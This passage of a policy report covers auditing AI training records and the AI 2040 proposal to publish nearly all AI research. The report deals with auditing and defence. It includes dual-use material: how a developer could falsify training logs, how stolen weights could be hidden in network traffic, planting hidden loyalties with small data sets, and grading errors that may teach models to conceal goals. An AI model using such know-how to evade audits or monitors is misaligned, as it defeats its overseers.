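1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that counts grader inputs containing a chain of thought, and both inspect its code.
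2. The developer loads encrypted training logs into the enclave.
3. The auditor checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program.
4. The program searches the logs and releases only the count.

The auditor learns whether the claim is true without seeing the tasks or the scoring rules. The attestation identifies the program, but it doesn't show that the logs are genuine or complete. The developer may also own the computer, and someone with physical control of the hardware has more ways to attack it. At AAL-4, auditors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

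OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tested enclaves with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The pilot used OpenMined's PySyft software and Nvidia H100 chips to evaluate a small language model that was not in commercial use. The aim was to let each side keep its own material private and share only the agreed results. Brundage and colleagues don't give the pilot's cost, but they write that such techniques must become much more efficient before they can work for leading models.

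The pilot is encouraging for tests of finished models. Checking training logs would be a different task, and the developer would also have to show where the logs came from.

### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor can test whether a training log is genuine by repeating some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. The best-known approach builds on an earlier idea called proof of learning, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) both describe. A version for an auditor could work as follows:

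1. **Commit to the inputs.** The developer gives the auditor a hash of the data, the code, the settings and the random seed, which determines the "random" choices made during training. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
2. **Save checkpoints.** During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, the state of the training algorithm and a list of the data used since the last save. It gives the auditor a hash of each checkpoint.
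3. **Select segments.** After training, the auditor chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. The developer can't alter those checkpoints without changing the hashes.
4. **Rerun them.** A trusted computer loads the checkpoint at the start of each interval and repeats the training with the recorded data.
5. **Compare the results.** If the new weights differ too much from the next saved checkpoint, the auditor rejects the record. The auditor has to allow small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

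A match shows that the recorded data and code could have produced that part of the training. The auditor also has to check that the final checkpoint is the model the developer uses. Even a genuine record can describe bad training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training hollow without credible claims about the data.

The trusted computer needs the weights and data for each segment, so the developer has to either let the auditor see them or keep them in an enclave. For reinforcement learning, the auditor would also need records of the model's attempts, the inputs to the graders and the scores, because the model writes much of its own training material.

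The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. If an auditor reruns a random 1% of the updates to the weights and 500 updates are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If only 10 are false, the chance is less than 10%.

Choi and colleagues also developed a check that relies on models temporarily performing better on data they have just seen. If a developer claims to have used a document shortly before saving a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict the document unusually well. In experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from research on proof of learning.

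Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that such statistical checks are poor at detecting undeclared data. A model can show the expected signs of learning from every declared document and still have learned from undeclared ones. Their method records a fingerprint of the weights after every update and reruns a random selection of updates. A secret change that left the fingerprint unchanged would have to alter many weights, so a rerun could detect it more easily.

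Liu and Sharma tested their method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1's base model, has about 330 times as many parameters as that model. Even if the percentages stayed the same, a 19% increase in training time could add as much as $19 million to a $100 million training run, if time accounts for most of the cost. That is several times the estimated annual cost of an AAL-3 audit.

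The method also depends on demanding assumptions. The faster version uses a disguised program that runs alongside the training, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate it. The verifier needs the model's initial state and final weights, so a developer that offers only an API would have to give the weights to an auditor or adapt the method to keep them hidden.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

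A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but hasn't learned which one is red.

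A developer could in principle use the same idea to prove that it trained certain weights on certain data with an agreed algorithm, without revealing the weights or the data. The auditor would not have to rerun any of the training. But the proof has to cover the arithmetic in every update, so the computation it requires grows with the length of the training.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) published *zkDL*, a system for proving such updates, and knew of no earlier one that could handle networks with millions of parameters. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

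DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, for 10,400 steps. If the time needed grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a system that took a full second per update for 10 million parameters would take almost 19 hours for each of R1-Zero's steps and about 22 years for the full run. This rough calculation ignores differences in the amount of text per step and the option of using many computers, but it shows why nobody proves the complete training of a leading model in this way.

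Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving something about the finished model:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test material.
4. The developer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on it.

The developer has to fix the model's weights before seeing the test material, so it can't tune the model for the test. Liang and colleagues benchmarked the main operations of several models separately. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking a proof took less than half a second. A complete proof could take longer because these times cover only the main operations. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which some developers consider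 highly sensitive.

Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it establishes only a test result, so it can't replace information about what the graders saw.

### Proving which model answered

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. It does not show how the developer trained that model. An evaluator would mainly use it to check that the public is using the same model the evaluator tested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

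The provider first publishes a 6.5 MB commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. One H100 chip could process about 110 tokens per second. A proof covering 1,024 tokens was about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds.

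Proofs of this kind have quickly become faster. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds, but it still uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text without a proof.

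FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only with models that activate part of their network for each token, and doesn't hide the architecture. It also requires whole-number arithmetic, whereas commercial services normally use decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies generated in the usual way with the whole-number version of the model, and none matched that version's preferred token at every position. An honest provider using ordinary arithmetic could therefore fail an exact check. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

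FlashProve could still be useful alongside an audit of training. If an auditor had examined the training records for a set of weights, and the provider had committed to those same weights, users could confirm that the audit applied to the model they were using.

### How many records to inspect

For many claims about training, an auditor could simply read a random sample of the records. If a fault affects a share f of episodes and the auditor inspects n of them, each one has a probability of 1 − f of being free of the fault. The chance of finding at least one affected episode is therefore

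1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to the shares that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their grading errors.

| Share affected | Chance with 100 episodes | Chance with 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | Over 99.99% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |

An auditor who finds nothing in 100 episodes can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 3% of them.

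The formula assumes that the inspector recognises the fault in every affected episode sampled. If the inspector notices it in only a fraction r of those episodes, the chance of finding it becomes 1 − (1 − rf)ⁿ. For a fault in 8% of episodes and a sample of 100, the chance falls to 98% if r is one half and to 55% if r is one tenth. An inspector can easily recognise a chain of thought in a grader's input but may miss a scoring rule that subtly rewards deception.

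The auditor also has to draw the sample at random from complete records. Anthropic's larger error affected only certain kinds of task, so an auditor given only coding tasks would have missed it, however many episodes they read. Hashes made during training would help, because a developer could not later remove a hashed record without leaving a gap. Compute accounting could reveal large training runs that the developer had never recorded.

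Searching every record makes more sense for rare faults that a computer can recognise. OpenAI found its grading errors with an automated system. An auditor could run a similar search on the developer's computers, read a small sample to check that the search worked, and publish only the number of affected episodes.

### Which claims an auditor can verify

These methods work best for precise claims about events that leave a record. An auditor could check whether graders received chains of thought, whether a particular document was in the training data, roughly how much computing power the developer used, and whether the model in use is the one the auditor examined. Each answer can be yes, no or a number, which reveals little about the rest of the method.

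If a developer is honest but may have made mistakes, vetted auditors with access to logs and a good search program are probably enough. Cryptography and repeated training become more valuable if the developer might falsify its records, but the evidence for those methods comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, or from proofs that don't cover training.

Other claims require judgement even if every record is genuine. An exact count of affected episodes wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI's grading error taught its models to conceal bad goals. METR couldn't have used a cryptographic proof to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring.

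Someone also has to decide which parts of training to check. For example, even a perfect search of the RL graders' inputs for Claude Mythos Preview would have missed the filters that could read chains of thought in its earlier training material.

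## The AI 2040 proposal to publish almost all AI research

An auditor can check only the parts of training that somebody has thought to ask about. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, proposes to remove that limitation by requiring companies to publish almost all of their AI research as they do it. Companies would withhold the model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material.

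The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters who earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of very powerful AI. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and tell it as a story that runs to 2040.

### The agreement behind the proposal

In the AI 2040 story, the American and Chinese governments decide that AI is advancing too fast to control, and agree to slow it down. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, from 2030 to 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to see how the other uses its AI chips. Each can also destroy the other's data centres if the agreement fails, but would lose its own in return.

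Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author did some of the writing for the scenario, explains how the two sides would find the chips. Only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory and use sales records to find most of the old ones. The forecasters estimate that the governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that might power a covert project.

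Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that both governments would raise together. AI 2040 proposes that most of the improvement come from more computing power and little from better algorithms, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them, but can't take back an idea once people know it.

### Four regimes for AI research

AI 2040 distinguishes research data centres, where companies train models and run experiments, from inference data centres, which only run approved models for customers. It compares four regimes for the research centres.

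| Regime | What leaves the research site | Who can inspect the research |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all algorithms, code and documentation, within a limit on outgoing data; weights, but only to inference centres | Anyone |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, with some redactions; weights, to inference centres; researchers, who come and go | US and Chinese auditors on site; the public sees only the reports |
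| Algorithmic security | Weights, to inference centres | Auditors and researchers who stay on site and can't communicate with the outside |
| A halt | Nothing, because nobody does large-scale research | Inspectors who visit sites and check declarations of computing power, without seeing algorithms |

Algorithmic security keeps both people and reports inside because researchers can carry methods out in their heads, and someone could hide pieces of the weights in an innocent-looking report, a technique called steganography. Nobody outside could supervise the project in detail, so both governments would have to trust the auditors' judgement.

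AI 2040 recommends total research transparency. It treats covert projects as a risk, but gives more weight to the risk that governments will regulate AI badly because too few people can see the evidence.

### How information would reach the public

Under total research transparency, each research site would sort its information into three databases:

- The **opaque internal database** holds the weights, the models' internal activity, some data sets and some training settings. No person can view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
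- The **transparent internal database** holds everything else, such as code, prompts and chains of thought. People inside the secure site can read it, and outsiders can request items from it.
- The **transparent public database** records everything that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do with its computers. Anyone can read it.

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a model's graders read its chain of thought. She bids in an auction for some of the site's outgoing data capacity and requests 100 random grader inputs. The site sends them to her and copies them to the public database. If each input is 100 kilobytes, the transfer takes about ten seconds.

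She could instead ask an AI to search the internal database and write a short report. She could also rent computing power at the site and experiment on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that companies logged their work.

### What a limit of 1 megabyte a second protects

AI 2040 proposes capping outgoing data at about 1 megabyte a second, mainly to stop anyone from stealing the weights. The table shows how long various materials would take to send out at that rate, assuming 2 kilobytes per question, one byte per parameter and 4 bytes per token.

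| Material | Approximate size | Time at the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short program | 3 MB | 3 seconds |
| The 88,000 reasoning questions that DeepSeek listed | 176 MB | 3 minutes |
| Weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 671 GB | 7.8 days |
| A terabyte of weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text | 59 TB | Almost two years |

The cap alone would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights by less than two weeks. But the site publishes whatever it sends out, so a thief who filled the connection with weights for that long would be conspicuous. The thief would have to hide them in ordinary traffic, which takes

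time = W / (b × h),

where W is the size of the weights, b is the cap and h is the share of outgoing data that the thief can use without anyone noticing. If h is 1%, a terabyte takes about 3.2 years. If h is 0.1%, it takes about 32 years.

Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. For one terabyte of weights, that is true only if hidden data can make up no more than about 0.1% of the traffic. Larger models would take longer to steal. A commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan sets numerical targets for verifying chips but none for how much hidden data the network traffic could carry. He thought researchers could probably calculate an upper bound.

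The cap gives no useful protection to algorithms, because they are tiny, and it isn't meant to. Small data sets are safe only if they stay in the opaque database. The cap also doesn't apply to the fast connection that carries weights to the inference centres, so those centres need equally good security. Because customers can send them any request, a competitor could try to distil a model from its answers.

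### How much would leak

AI 2040 gives rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under each regime: 67% under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. Its authors say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are.

AI 2040 argues that a new architecture or a better optimisation algorithm is easy to pass on, unlike a huge library of RL environments, software that a company has designed around particular chips, or a technique that works only with enormous computing power. This helps explain why the estimate for total transparency is well below 100%. Under filtered transparency, AI 2040 predicts that most leaks would come from researchers who leave the site and remember what they saw.

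These figures support the argument for publication by making the additional loss look fairly small. If 47% would leak anyway, publishing adds only 20 percentage points, but if filtered transparency leaked only 20%, publishing would more than triple the loss. The estimates also give no time period, which matters because a covert project would gain much more from a method that leaks in a week than from one that leaks in five years.

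Security specialists at RAND, a research organisation, partly support AI 2040's pessimism about secrecy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. The paper defines five levels of protection. The top two, meant to protect against highly capable states, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of the measures could take years to prepare.

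Companies have also failed to stop much weaker attackers. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also find that organisations can make meaningful improvements at every level, mainly by dividing information so that few people know a complete method. Filtered transparency might therefore leak less than 47% if sites divided their research this way, so the difficulty of perfect secrecy is a weak reason to give up partial secrecy.

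### The case for publishing

AI 2040's main argument concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Officials who judge one today depend on experts at the company they are regulating, because few others have seen the evidence. Rival companies would be better critics of one another, but they share an interest in avoiding regulation of the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and other outsiders could look for mistakes, and courts could judge whether a regulator had treated a company fairly.

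A METR evaluator who had just run the Frontier Risk Report supported this argument from experience. In a reply on the blog Planned Obsolescence, titled "Total research transparency would be nice", she wrote that she had to show in advance how each question to the companies related to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask about dangers it already had in mind, but could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of hers compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints and having to ask the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

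For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the information behind the report. Once the companies had finished their redactions, a wider group joined the discussion and raised many new considerations. METR also thought rules would be much easier to enforce if research were public. For example, many companies say they intend not to put too much training pressure on the chain of thought, and researchers at rival companies could see whether a competitor was breaking the spirit of that promise.

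Her account is good evidence that evaluators miss things when they are limited to narrow questions and small teams. It is weaker evidence for publishing everything, because letting evaluators ask open questions and consult more colleagues would avoid much of the problem.

AI 2040 also argues that companies race partly because a secret method gives them an advantage. Its example is "neuralese", or reasoning that a model does without readable text. A company might develop neuralese, even though it makes the model harder to monitor, for fear that a rival will do so first. If every company could see its rivals' research and copy it at once, neuralese would offer little advantage and none of them would need to hurry.

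Readers replied that the first company to use a method would still gain something, and that companies might switch to research that works only with their own data or hardware. AI 2040 accepts that publication would reduce investment in algorithms, but treats this as a benefit because its authors want progress to come from chips.

The last main argument is that publishing every step of training would help expose hidden loyalties. A developer, or a government putting pressure on one, could secretly train a model to serve its interests, but doing so would leave public evidence. The opaque database weakens this protection. The AuditBench researchers needed only 6,000 conversations to plant behaviours in models, and a set that small could be hidden in the database, where no person may view it. Someone independent would have to control what goes into the database, or at least run searches on it.

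### Objections

AI 2040 acknowledges that published algorithms would help covert projects, but expects a shortage of chips to hold them back. In one version of the story, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million, half of them in AI research. The project therefore has about 0.5% as much computing power as open research, and AI 2040 expects it to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

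This defence fails if somebody discovers a method that needs few chips. One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion thought this was likely and wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, as they did with military radar. One author replied that this would damage public debate about risk, though he was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn the method and could secretly use it.

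A related objection is that people could apply new methods to open models they have already downloaded. This is plausible, since DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on the training that turned its base model into R1. Limits on new chips or outgoing weights would not prevent this, because the weights are already public.

Publication also can't be undone, so if the agreement collapsed, dozens of companies might know how to build what only one or two could have built before. Asked about this lost lead in the discussion, an author said that better monitoring and lie detectors would rule out covert projects by 2040. But that doesn't cover a government that openly leaves the agreement.

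AI 2040 lists two further disadvantages. A company that must publish every result may avoid tests that could make it look bad. This matters less for problems that outsiders can find themselves, such as exposed chains of thought, than for expensive research that only the company is likely to fund. The leading companies and much of the US government would also probably oppose the plan, because it would give the companies' most valuable methods to competitors and to China.

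Even full publication would not settle what to do about a dangerous discovery. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents eventually agree to a ban after threatening and shouting at each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports public knowledge of training but objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving such disputes. An author replied that well-informed bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but each side might be unwilling to sign without knowing how the other would use what it learned.

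Regulators might also act too slowly. Another critic imagined an Indian company whose paper is too vague for others to reproduce. By the time an American agency with 200 staff has made enquiries, rivals have copied the technique. Signs that it makes models less trustworthy appear only later. Direct access to the code would make up for the vague paper but would not prevent the delay.

### Without the international agreement

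The argument about racing depends heavily on the agreement. A company that published alone would reveal its methods to its rivals and still have to compete with theirs. A government could require all its own companies to publish, but foreign companies would gain the same information without sharing anything in return.

Publishing would also be riskier. Under the agreement, anyone who misused a published method would have few chips and would be hiding from inspectors. Without it, a rival state or company could use the method openly in its largest data centres. The proposal's main defences against leaks, tracking chips and slowing the development of new algorithms, would both be missing.

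The arguments about scrutiny and hidden loyalties depend less on a treaty, because a developer can open its records to outsiders without one. It could let evaluators ask open-ended questions, search its training data and consult colleagues elsewhere about what they find. It could also adopt parts of the technical design on its own, such as the cap on outgoing data and a log of every search. Confidential evaluators would be a weaker safeguard if the government that chose them were trying to plant a hidden loyalty.

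The evaluator who wrote in Planned Obsolescence thinks total transparency would be very hard to achieve. She considers a more limited system of third-party auditing more likely, with more evaluators working inside companies. But she warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems are trustworthy.
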